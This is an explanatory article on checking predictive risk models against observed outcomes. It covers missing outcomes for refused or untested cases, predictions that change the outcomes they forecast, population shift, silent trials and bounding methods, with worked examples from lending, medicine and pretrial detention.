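# Checking a predictive model against outcomes: missing feedback, altered outcomes and population shift

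## How an outcome can confirm or refute a risk prediction

A risk model is a rule or statistical model that estimates the probability of a defined outcome in each case, such as a loan applicant defaulting or a patient having cancer. This probability is called the case's score. The paper *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* lists treatment, lending, college admission and pretrial detention among the decisions that risk estimates guide. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions where judges have such tools for pretrial decisions.

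A risk score is a forecast, so the natural way to check it is to wait and see whether people with high scores default or fall ill more often than people with low scores, and about as often as the scores imply. Outcome feedback means learning what happened in a case after the model scored it. Whether that feedback can confirm or refute the predictions depends on how many outcomes arrive, which cases they come from, and what people did between the prediction and the outcome.

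### From a case to an outcome

An institution records some facts about a case, such as income, age or test results, and the model turns them into a score. The institution compares the score with a threshold, where the decision changes, for example from accept to reject. Someone then acts, and some time later the outcome does or doesn't occur. Liu and colleagues treat the decision as a separate step because people often decide how to act on the score. A judge, for example, can see a high score and still release the defendant.

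The choice of threshold depends on capacity and on the consequences of acting or not acting, so the model alone can't determine it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery. Of ten women who score exactly 10%, about one can be expected to have cancer, so using that threshold means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. The clinicians consulted about ADNEX considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

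### Why one outcome says little and many say more

A single outcome can't show whether a risk score strictly between 0 and 100% was right, because either result is compatible with it. If a borrower with a predicted default risk of 20% defaults, the model may still be right, since about one in five such borrowers should default. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, attribute the difficulty to the fact that the event happens only once. Alice either dies in the next 12 months or she doesn't, and nobody can rerun the year many times and average the results.

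Groups are another matter. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, asks what separates a prediction of 0.6 from a prediction of 0.9, given that the event either happens or doesn't, and finds the difference in counts: about 60 of 100 events should occur at 0.6, and about 90 of 100 at 0.9. Ten events would hardly do. Eight occurrences out of ten have a probability of 12% if the true rate is 0.6 and 19% if it is 0.9, which is no basis for choosing between them. With 100 independent events, the count will usually fall within ten of 60 or within six of 90, so 88 occurrences would sink the prediction of 0.6. (Independence matters here. A recession makes many borrowers default together, and 100 loans from one bad year carry less information than 100 loans spread over ten.)

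None of this requires a belief in "true" individual probabilities. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) judges forecasts directly against what happened. Over a long run of cases, the average forecast should be close to the proportion of cases in which the event occurred. Dawid regards this as a minimal sanity check, and forecasters of very different skill can pass it. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day will pass, and so will one who says either 0 or 100% and is always right.

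A stricter test compares the model's average score within a group to the observed frequency in that group. Roth and colleagues point out that any large, well-defined group will serve, such as 65-year-old women with a history of high blood pressure. If the two numbers differ by more than chance allows, the model is wrong. They also show that when two models differ substantially on many people, an analyst can find a large group for which their average predictions differ too. Measuring the outcomes in that group will then show that at least one of the models is wrong.

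Passing a test against outcomes is weaker evidence about a model than failing one. Roth and colleagues imagine a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's probability was already 0 or 1. The rain records would look the same in both worlds. A model that passes many tests deserves some trust for the groups it was tested on, but a better model may still exist.

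### The measures of accuracy

Suppose a model has scored 200 patients for a disease, and doctors later established whether each one had it. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Score | Patients | With the disease | Without it | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 30% | 60 | 18 | 42 | 30% |
| 70% | 40 | 22 | 18 | 55% |
| All | 200 | 50 | 150 | 25% |

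The base rate is the share of all cases in the population that have the outcome: 50 of 200, or 25%.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In this table, the two match for patients scored 10% and 30%, but only 55% of those scored 70% have the disease. The scores add up to 10 + 18 + 28 = 56 expected sick patients, and 50 were observed. The ratio of observed to expected is therefore 0.89, and a ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates risk on average. If 70% were the correct risk for the top group, chance alone would produce 22 or fewer sick patients out of 40 about 3% of the time. This is reason to suspect that the model is miscalibrated for that group, and to collect more cases. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in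 the smaller outcome group, and this table has 50.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, with ties counted as half. The table yields 50 × 150 = 7,500 such pairs. The sick patient has the higher score in 4,524 of them, and the scores tie in another 2,052. The AUC is therefore (4,524 + 1,026) / 7,500 = 0.74, where 0.5 means no ability to rank and 1 means perfect ranking. A model that gave all 200 patients a score of 25% would predict the total number of sick patients exactly but have an AUC of 0.5. Dividing every score in the table by ten would leave the AUC at 0.74, because the order is unchanged, but would make the probabilities far too low.

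The remaining measures depend on a threshold. Suppose the clinic flags the 100 patients who score 30% or more, and 40 of them are sick.

- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the model flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that the model does not flag: 90 of 150, or 60%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome: 40 of 100, or 40%.

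If the clinic raises the threshold to 70%, sensitivity drops to 44% (22 of 50), while specificity rises to 88% and positive predictive value to 55%. The model hasn't changed, so a reported sensitivity means little without its threshold.

Positive predictive value also depends heavily on the base rate. If sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 60%, but only 10 of 200 patients are sick, the model will flag 8 of the sick and 76 of the healthy. Fewer than one in ten flagged patients will then have the disease.

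In a real example, among 894 women with known outcomes, ADNEX flagged 578 at the 10% threshold, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour. Of the 316 it did not flag, 20 had one. Its sensitivity was therefore 95%, its specificity 64% and its positive predictive value 72%, with a base rate of 49%. The AUC was 0.91, yet Van Calster, Collins and colleagues found 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. ADNEX ranked these women very well but underestimated their risk on average, which a hospital that looked only at the AUC would have missed.

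### A lender with 1,000 applicants

A complete table is often unavailable. For example, a lender's model might rate 600 of 1,000 applicants as low risk and the other 400 as high risk. The lender gives loans to the 600, of whom 60 default, and refuses the 400.

| Model's rating | Decision | Applicants | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Loan | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| High risk | Refusal | 400 | unknown | unknown |

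The lender now knows that 10% of the accepted applicants defaulted, and it can compare that figure with their average score. It can also check whether the defaulters among the 600 had higher scores than the others. It can therefore test the model's calibration and discrimination, but only among applicants the model had scored as low risk.

The lender cannot calculate the other measures. Sensitivity is the share of all would-be defaulters whom the model flagged, and the lender has counted only the 60 whom the model failed to flag. For specificity, it would need to know how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. The positive predictive value depends entirely on the empty row, and the base rate depends on both rows. The known outcomes limit the possible values of some of these figures but do not determine them. If one in ten of all applicants would default, lending to 600 chosen at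 random would also give a repayment rate of about 90%.

### Three obstacles

A lender can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. This is usually called the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision accepted, released or tested. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while consulting on small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model was right about loans that it would have refused but the human loan officers had made, but there were no such records for loans that the model would have made and the officers had refused. Kozodoi (2024), in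 *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explains that lenders use data on previously accepted applicants both to build models and to check them, so the missing outcomes affect both steps.

A decision based on a prediction can also alter the outcome before anyone observes it. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so a rain forecast can be tested fairly whatever people do about it. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that charges higher interest to customers with high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. It also describes schools that give extra help to students whom a model expects to drop out. If the help works, the students graduate and the model looks wrong, although its warning may have been correct. A prediction is called performative when it changes the outcomes or the population it is about because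 people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry, which is much older than the term, to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described.

Population shift is any difference between the cases a model was built on and those it now scores, and its several types affect accuracy differently. One example involves EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died, against an average prediction of 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died, against an average prediction of 7.6%. The AUC showed no steady decline over the decade. Even a careful check in 2001 would have been a poor guide to the accuracy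 of the model's probabilities in 2011.

These obstacles can occur together. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lending in which applicants respond to the model, and the lender sees repayment only from those who score above the threshold. The lender therefore has to learn about a population that its model is changing, using only data from the applicants the model approved.

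Even when an outcome is observed, it may come late or measure the wrong thing. Roth and colleagues mention predictions of death within 12 months, of violent crime within 18 months of parole, and of breast cancer before the age of 50. Checking a young woman's breast cancer score could take decades. Institutions also often record a proxy in place of the outcome they care about. Courts know about re-arrests, which leave out crimes that police never solve. Liu and colleagues describe health systems that wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need but predicted their future costs instead, because the data they had were billing records.

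## Finding out which outcomes will be seen, and when

Most gaps in outcome feedback are predictable. An institution can find them before it calculates any measure of accuracy, by taking each kind of case separately (accepted and refused applicants, or tested and untested patients) and asking four questions:

1. Does the outcome exist whatever the institution decides?
2. Does anyone record it?
3. Could the decision have changed it?
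4. Does it arrive before the institution must make its next decisions?

Here are the answers for seven common kinds of prediction.

| What the model predicts | Exists whatever the decision? | Who records it? | Could the decision change it? | When does it arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | Yes | Weather stations, every day | No | The next day |
| Default on a loan | Only if the lender makes the loan | The lender, for its own loans | Yes, for example through the interest rate | Months or years later |
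| Missed court date or new crime on bail | Only if the judge releases the defendant | Courts record missed dates; police learn of only some crimes | Yes, through the conditions of release | By the end of the court case |
| Disease in a patient | Yes | A doctor, if someone tests for it or symptoms appear | Not if the disease is already there | Hours or days after a test, perhaps years without one |
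| Performance in a job | Only if the employer hires the applicant | Managers, through ratings or sales figures | Yes, through training and supervision | Months or years later |
| Fraud in a benefit claim | Yes | An investigator, if someone checks the claim | Not for a claim already made | After the investigation |
| Harm to a child after a report to a welfare agency | Yes | Hospitals and the agency, in part | Yes, if the agency steps in | Months or years later |

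Only the rain forecast has a favourable answer in every column. Some economists argue that many policy problems, like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, require only a good prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports finding no real problem of this kind in its analysis, though it was concerned with choosing the right action rather than checking the prediction.

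Laboratory research can make feedback on every case seem normal, but few institutions get it. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write in *Ground(less) Truth* that experiments on how people use models often ask participants to judge the nutritional content of food or count objects in a picture. The right answer is available whatever the participant decides, so the experimenter can always give feedback.

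Which outcomes an institution will see, and when, also depends on how it defines the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a child-welfare agency that predicts placement in foster care will observe it only among the families it investigates. A later hospital visit or a new report of abuse can occur in any family, so an agency that also tracks those has some information about the reports it did not investigate.

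### Unseen outcomes and outcomes that never come about

An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a doctor could still find out by ordering the test. But a refused loan is never repaid or defaulted on, so there is no outcome to find. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) treats both situations as selective labels and offers a method that covers both. The difference matters to someone planning a check because only the patient's missing outcome can still be obtained after the decision.

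Asking whether a refused applicant would have repaid is incomplete without specifying the loan. An applicant who would repay £2,000 at 6% interest might default on £20,000 at 30%. The lender may learn that the applicant later repaid another lender, which is useful evidence, but it concerns a different loan.

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish decisions that grant an opportunity from decisions that provide help. A lender or a judge wants to know the risk of granting a loan or release, and can observe the outcome among the people who were granted one. A school that offers tutoring wants to know which students would fail without it, and can observe that only among the students who did not receive it.

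Where the gaps fall in the range of scores also matters. Lenders refuse applicants with high scores, so their missing outcomes are mostly at the top. A clinic that tests only high-scoring patients lacks outcomes at the bottom, as does a fraud office that investigates only high-scoring claims. Suppose the office has 10,000 claims, investigates the 500 that its model flags, and finds fraud in 200. It can calculate that the positive predictive value is 40%, which the lender with 400 refused applicants could not do. But it can't calculate the sensitivity. If the other 9,500 claims contain 50 frauds, the model flagged 200 of 250, or 80%. If they contain 800, it flagged 200 of 1,000, or 20%.

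### Tests on records, later periods and other sites

An institution can get some feedback on a model without acting on it. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes the testing sequence at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which develops models for Duke's hospitals. The team trains a model on past patients and tests it on other patients from the same records. When possible, it then tests the model on more recent patients, and on patients from community hospitals as well as the main academic one. The team runs the model on live data only if it passes these tests.

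Testing the model on past records takes little time or money, because the outcomes are already in. The test shows whether the model has found patterns that hold beyond the cases used to build it. But it can greatly overstate the model's accuracy if the records contain information that was not available at the time of the prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of discharge codes, notes that doctors wrote later and test results that the laboratory had not yet reported. A model that uses a discharge code to "predict" a disease on the day of admission will do very well on past records, but it can't do the same for new patients because their discharge codes don't exist yet.

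Testing a model on cases from after its training period comes closer to real use, because a model in use scores cases that arrive after it was built. Such a test can reveal a decline in performance that a random split of the same years would hide. But it still uses stored records, and it cannot go past the last date for which outcomes are complete.

Testing a model at other sites shows how much it depends on the practices of the site where it was built. The best-known failure is the Epic Sepsis Model, which US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Yang and colleagues recount that outside researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. Liu and colleagues report that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all patients. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted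 it by then. Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version after the study and the news coverage that followed, according to Wang and colleagues.

Even an AUC of 0.63 may overstate how well the model could do what hospitals wanted, which was to warn them before doctors suspected sepsis. Medical records reflect what doctors already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and a model can use that order to raise the patient's score. The timestamps are correct in this case, because the order was in the record when the model ran. Yang and colleagues cite an evaluation of an early version of the Epic model that found an AUC of 0.62 for all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluators also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing.

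The two figures come from different sets of predictions, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how much of the model's performance came from the doctors' activity. The result also doesn't hold for every model, as an updated version of the Epic model scored only slightly lower in a similar comparison, falling from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Doctors' activity can still be very informative. Yang and colleagues also describe models that used only administrative data and the activity of care teams across about 42.9 million hospitalisations. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, these models came close to the published accuracy of models that had the full record.

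### Silent running

Silent running means scoring live cases without showing anyone the scores, then comparing the scores with the outcomes. The scores can't influence any decision, so a bad model does no harm and its predictions can't change the outcomes. *STEP (2026)*, a paper on silent trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. When it ran silently in the clinic from August to December 2020, on 523 kidneys, its AUC was 0.50. At the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

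The main cause of the poor performance was the format of the image files. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team converted the new images to JPEG and ran the model on them again, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, because the new ones were younger and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, but adding age and side to the model had raised the AUC only to 0.51. They retrained the model with the new cases included and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it reached 0.91. A test on the old records could not have revealed the problem, because all of those images were JPEGs.

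In this trial, the team counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had an operation, so the model was really predicting whether surgeons would operate. The trial began in August 2020 and the paper appeared in August 2022, so there were at most two years after a scan in which an operation could be recorded, but doctors often monitor these children for several years.

Other silent trials have found smaller losses. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-week trial of 12 models at Stanford Health Care in early 2023. Each model predicted whether a laboratory result, such as sodium or haemoglobin, would fall outside the normal range. All 12 had a lower AUC on live data than on past records. The drop was negligible for calcium, from 0.80 to 0.79, but larger for sodium, from 0.79 to 0.71. The researchers suggest that the population may have changed, that some data in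 the research database was not available in time on the live system, and that the fields in the two systems may not have matched perfectly.

Systems built on language models face the same problem. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested one that reads doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for detecting current side effects in past notes. The score was 0.76 in a silent run on 884 new notes in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the second also covers past side effects and judgements about severity and cause. Missing outcomes can't explain any of the drop, because people could review every note.

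### The gaps that a silent run leaves open

During a silent run, someone other than the model still makes the decisions, and those decisions determine which outcomes will be seen. Suppose a lender's officers handle 1,000 applications while a new model runs in the background. The officers accept 600 and the model would also accept 600, but they disagree about some applicants.

| | Officers lend | Officers refuse |
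|---|---|---|
| Model would accept | 480 | 120 |
| Model would refuse | 120 | 280 |

No outcome will arrive for the 120 people whom the model would have accepted and the officers turned away. D'Amour met the same gap with small loans. The new policy would differ from the old one by making these loans. The 120 people whom the officers accepted against the model's advice are also an unrepresentative sample of those it would have refused, since the officers presumably saw something reassuring about them. Methods for handling missing outcomes address how far this can distort the measured accuracy.

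The Stanford trial shows that the size of the gap depends on the model's intended use. The models ran when a doctor signed an order for a test, so results were available only for tests that doctors ordered. That was enough for the researchers' purpose of identifying unnecessary orders, because every relevant case is an order. The same trial would be weak evidence for a model meant to suggest tests that doctors had overlooked. Corbin and colleagues also warn that if the hospital starts to cancel orders based on the model's predictions, the most predictable results will disappear from the data.

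Existing decisions can also change outcomes during a silent run. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance (2024)* describes a project with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict which tenants facing eviction would need homelessness services within 12 months. The researchers listed the 100 people at highest risk as of 1 September 2022, while the county kept distributing rental assistance as usual. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning (2025)* reports that 22 of the 100 used homelessness services over the following year, close to the roughly 20% the researchers expected.

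Twelve people on the list received rental assistance during that time. If it kept any of them in their homes, the figure of 22 underestimates what would have happened without help. With only 12 people the error can't be large, but a county that already helped most of the people at risk would find such a model much harder to test. The run also didn't test whether assistance would prevent homelessness among the people on the list, and the researchers planned a randomised trial to find out.

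### How long the outcome takes

The Allegheny run needed a year because the prediction covered a year. Hospital outcomes often arrive much sooner. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports silent predictions of how long children would stay in hospital. Each outcome was known when the child went home, and after six months there were 1,052 admissions to check.

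Even when outcomes arrive quickly, there may be too few cases. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports on a silent run in May and June 2020 with an outcome window of only 96 hours. Of 375 chest X-ray examinations, 38 preceded a deterioration, far fewer than the usual rule of thumb of 100 to 200. The run did show that the base rate had fallen from 20.3% in the earlier test data to 10.1%, which would by itself lower the positive predictive value.

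Loan outcomes are among the slower ones to arrive. If a lender predicts default within 24 months of making a loan and checks its model in December 2026, it will have complete outcomes only for loans made by December 2024. A loan from June 2025 that has already defaulted has a known outcome, but the outcome of one still in good standing may not be known until June 2027.

A lender that checks the model on recent loans can easily go wrong in two ways. Suppose that 10% of loans default within 24 months, spread evenly over the period, and that the model correctly predicts 10%. Of 1,000 loans made in December 2025, about 50 will have defaulted by December 2026. If the lender counts the other 950 as good, the default rate is 5% and the model seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the lender leaves out the 950 because their outcomes are still open, the default rate is 100%. A fair comparison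 uses loans of the same age, comparing the share of December 2025 loans that defaulted in their first 12 months with the same share for December 2024 loans.

Because of the delay, testing a model on a later period also means training it on older data. A lender that builds a model in December 2026 and holds back the loans of 2024 for testing has to train it on loans made in 2023 or earlier. Its newest training case is three years old by the time it scores its first real applicant. If the lender had instead put a model into use in January 2025, it would have relied on that model for two years of decisions before the first month's loans were complete.

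*AI as an intervention* suggests that a silent trial can shorten the wait by using an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. A lender interested in defaults, for example, might count missed payments in the first six months. This works as long as early missed payments correlate with later defaults, but a change in the lender's policy can break that link. If the lender starts offering new borrowers a three-month payment holiday, early missed payments will fall even if just as many people eventually default.

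### When the recorded outcome stands in for another

The lender can compare missed payments with defaults once the 24 months are up, but often the outcome of interest is never observed and only the proxy is available. Employers have this problem with job performance. Wang and colleagues mention models that predict sales for sales staff, one-year retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors, none of which covers how someone treats colleagues. In medicine, *Progress in sepsis prediction models* notes that researchers often define sepsis partly by whether doctors took cultures and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected may therefore count as healthy.

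Arrest can be a misleading proxy for crime even when a model predicts it well. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 released defendants, and 200 in each commit a new crime. Police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest 100 of the 200. In the other they arrest 50. A model that predicts 10% for the first neighbourhood and 5% for the second is perfectly calibrated for arrests. But the rate of new crime is 20% in both, so the model greatly underestimates crime and makes one group look twice as risky as the other, which collecting more arrest records would not correct.

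*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that a proxy can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer crimes to get the same record, and so may be less likely to commit another, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses information about the area then predicts arrests better, but crimes worse, than a model that leaves it out.

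The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They compared a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used the level of policing where the arrest took place. Nobody had data on actual crimes, so they simulated them under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted crime better when, among people of the same age and arrest record, those from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend. The model that included policing predicted better when they assumed a strong enough relationship in the other direction. Nobody can tell from the arrest data which assumption is right.

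A model trained on a poorly chosen outcome can sometimes be checked against a better one. The same researchers trained models to predict medical costs, then checked them against whether each patient had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. A model that used only current health found more of these patients than one that also used past costs and demographic data, however many places the care programme had.

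Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison with a second outcome. They also describe the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from research on child welfare in which people imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly, then list the worries they would still have. In the bail example, a judge with perfect predictions of arrests still could not tell which of the two neighbourhoods had more crime.

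## Measuring accuracy when rejected or untested cases have no outcome

An institution that has chosen a good outcome to measure and waited for it may still lack that outcome for the cases it rejected or never tested. It has to make assumptions about those cases to calculate most measures of accuracy. Stronger assumptions give more precise estimates, but those estimates are wrong if the assumptions are false.

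Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe the problem formally. Each case has recorded features X, such as income or age, and a true outcome Y*, which in the simplest case is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A third variable, Z, is 1 if someone observes the outcome and 0 otherwise. The records contain X, Z and the product Y = ZY*, so Y equals the true outcome when Z is 1 and is 0 whatever the true outcome when Z is 0.

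For loan applicants with features x, the overall risk of default combines the accepted and the refused:

P(Y* = 1 | x) = P(Z = 1 | x) × P(Y* = 1 | x, Z = 1) + P(Z = 0 | x) × P(Y* = 1 | x, Z = 0)

The lender can estimate the share of these applicants it accepted, the share it refused, and the default rate among the accepted. It doesn't know the last term, the default rate among the refused. Making ten times as many loans in the same way would improve the first three estimates but provide no information about the last term.

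### What the lender can work out

The lender in the earlier example refused the 400 applicants its model rated high risk, and 60 of the 600 it accepted defaulted. Let d be the number of refused applicants who would have defaulted on the same loan. The model was right about the 540 who repaid and about these d people, so its overall accuracy is (540 + d)/1,000. The other measures also depend on d.

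| Measure | Formula | d = 0 | d = 40 | d = 160 | d = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (60 + d)/1,000 | 6% | 10% | 22% | 46% |
| Overall accuracy | (540 + d)/1,000 | 54% | 58% | 70% | 94% |
| Sensitivity | d/(60 + d) | 0% | 40% | 73% | 87% |
| Specificity | 540/(940 − d) | 57% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | d/400 | 0% | 10% | 40% | 100% |

If d is 40, then 10% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the same rate as among the accepted, so the model has no skill. If d is 160, the refused applicants would have defaulted at four times the rate of the accepted ones, so the model is useful. In both cases, the lender sees 90% of its loans repaid.

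The columns for d = 0 and d = 400 give bounds that require no assumption about the refused applicants. Overall accuracy lies between 54% and 94%, and sensitivity between 0% and 87%. The accuracy range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the outcomes are missing. A lender that refused 50 of 1,000 applicants would have a range of five points, which might be narrow enough to be useful.

### Narrower bounds

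Even when the bounds are wide, we can sometimes tell which of two models is better. Liu, Molinari and Velez study whether a different model could be more accurate for each of two groups without widening the gap in how often the groups receive a favourable decision. They fill in every missing outcome with the existing model's prediction, so that model counts as correct in all of those cases. If the other model is still more accurate, it would be more accurate whatever the missing outcomes were.

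The same reasoning works with simple counts. Suppose a lender knows the outcomes of 600 applicants, and its old model was wrong about 150 of them and a new one about 100. Among the 400 applicants without outcomes, the two models disagree about only 30. Where the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only those 30 can change the difference between their totals. Even if the old model is right about all 30, the new one makes 20 fewer mistakes in total. But if they disagreed about 80, the lender couldn't tell which model made fewer mistakes.

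Sometimes the known outcomes can't show which of two models is more accurate. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) imagines a population in which 25% of outcomes are known, half of them 1 and half 0. A model that always predicts 0 and a model that always predicts 1 are each wrong about half of the known cases. If every missing outcome is 0, the model that predicts 0 is wrong about 12.5% of the whole population and the model that predicts 1 is wrong about 87.5%. If every missing outcome is 1, these error rates are reversed.

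Such extremes are rarely plausible, so Mansouri narrows the range by limiting how much accepted and refused cases with the same recorded features can differ. The limit, written Γ, applies to the odds, meaning the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If accepted applicants with certain features default at rate p, the rate among refused applicants with those features must lie between

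p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

Suppose 200 applicants have the same recorded features, and the lender accepted 100 of them, of whom 20 defaulted. With Γ = 1, the refused applicants have the same 20% risk. With Γ = 2, their risk is between 11% and 33%, which puts the default rate for all 200 between about 16% and 27%. With no limit on Γ, the overall rate could be from 10% to 60%.

The lender has to choose Γ from outside knowledge, because the loan records are consistent with any value. But it can calculate how large Γ would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If a model looks worthwhile for every Γ up to 5, a critic would have to argue that refused applicants' odds of default were more than five times those of accepted applicants with the same recorded details.

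When missing outcomes can be recovered, Mansouri's method also shows which to recover first. For example, a hospital may not know what happened to patients who went elsewhere for later care, but it could link their records. The method prioritizes the outcomes that would remove the most uncertainty for the cost of recovering them. Mansouri tested this by hiding known loan repayment outcomes. Recovering about 16% of them in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty about the model's large errors, compared with 16% when the same share was recovered at random.

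### Reweighting and imputation

An institution can get a single estimate instead of a range by assuming that cases with the same recorded features have the same risk, whether or not anyone observed their outcomes. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random", although the decisions needn't be random overall. A lender may refuse most people with irregular incomes, provided that those it accepts are as risky as those it refuses.

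Suppose that loan officers, and not the model, chose the 600 borrowers, and that income is the only recorded feature.

| Income | Applicants | Accepted | Defaulted | Weight | Estimated defaults among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 600 | 500 | 40 | 1.2 | 48 |
| Irregular | 400 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60 | | 128 |

Reweighting counts each accepted case once for itself and once more for each refused case it represents. The lender accepted one in four applicants with irregular incomes, so each accepted applicant in that group counts four times. The estimated base rate among all applicants is 12.8%, compared with 10% among those accepted.

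The correction has a larger effect on the accuracy of a model that flags everyone with an irregular income. Among accepted applicants, the model flags 20 of the 60 defaulters, a sensitivity of 33%. After reweighting, it flags 80 of 128, or 63%, and its specificity falls from 85% to 63%.

Imputation fills in the missing outcomes instead. At a default rate of 8%, the 100 refused applicants with steady incomes would have had eight defaults, and at 20%, the 300 with irregular incomes would have had 60. Adding the 60 known defaults gives 128 again. The two methods agree exactly because there are only two kinds of applicant. With hundreds of features, reweighting needs a second model to estimate each applicant's chance of acceptance, and imputation needs one to estimate the chance of default. Either model can be wrong. Liu, Molinari and Velez combine the two methods to reduce the effect of errors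 in the estimated chance of acceptance.

### Where both methods fail

Reweighting also requires the institution to have accepted at least some cases of every kind, a condition called overlap. The original lender doesn't meet it because it refused all 400 applicants whom its model rated as high risk, so there are no accepted high-risk applicants to give extra weight to. Imputation will still produce an estimate, but only by extending a pattern found among low-risk applicants to high-risk applicants, who are unlike any of them.

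De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that a lack of overlap is normal when people make decisions by predicting the outcome, because the cases that seem most obvious to them never get an outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a court may have no records of how they behave on bail.

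Reweighting can also fail because the decision-maker knows something that the records leave out. In Kozodoi's example, a model with no data on court judgments would accept certain applicants, but staff refuse them because they have a County Court Judgment for debt. Liu, Molinari and Velez mention interviews and documents as other sources of such information. If the loan officers interviewed the 400 applicants with irregular incomes and chose the 100 who seemed most reliable, the other 300 were probably riskier. A default rate of 40% among them would mean 120 defaults instead of the 60 that reweighting implies.

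Avoiding one of these problems tends to cause the other. A lender that always follows its model has no unrecorded reasons for its decisions, but it accepts no applicants above the threshold. Officers who use their own judgement accept some applicants with high scores, but often for reasons they don't record. Accepting some applicants of every kind at random would avoid both problems.

Statisticians have tried to allow for unrecorded reasons by using a "shadow variable". This is a recorded feature that helps to predict the outcome but has no influence on the decision once the outcome and the other features are fixed. In lending, it would be a predictor of default that the lender ignored. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable shadow variable in that study's data or in a second, much larger dataset.

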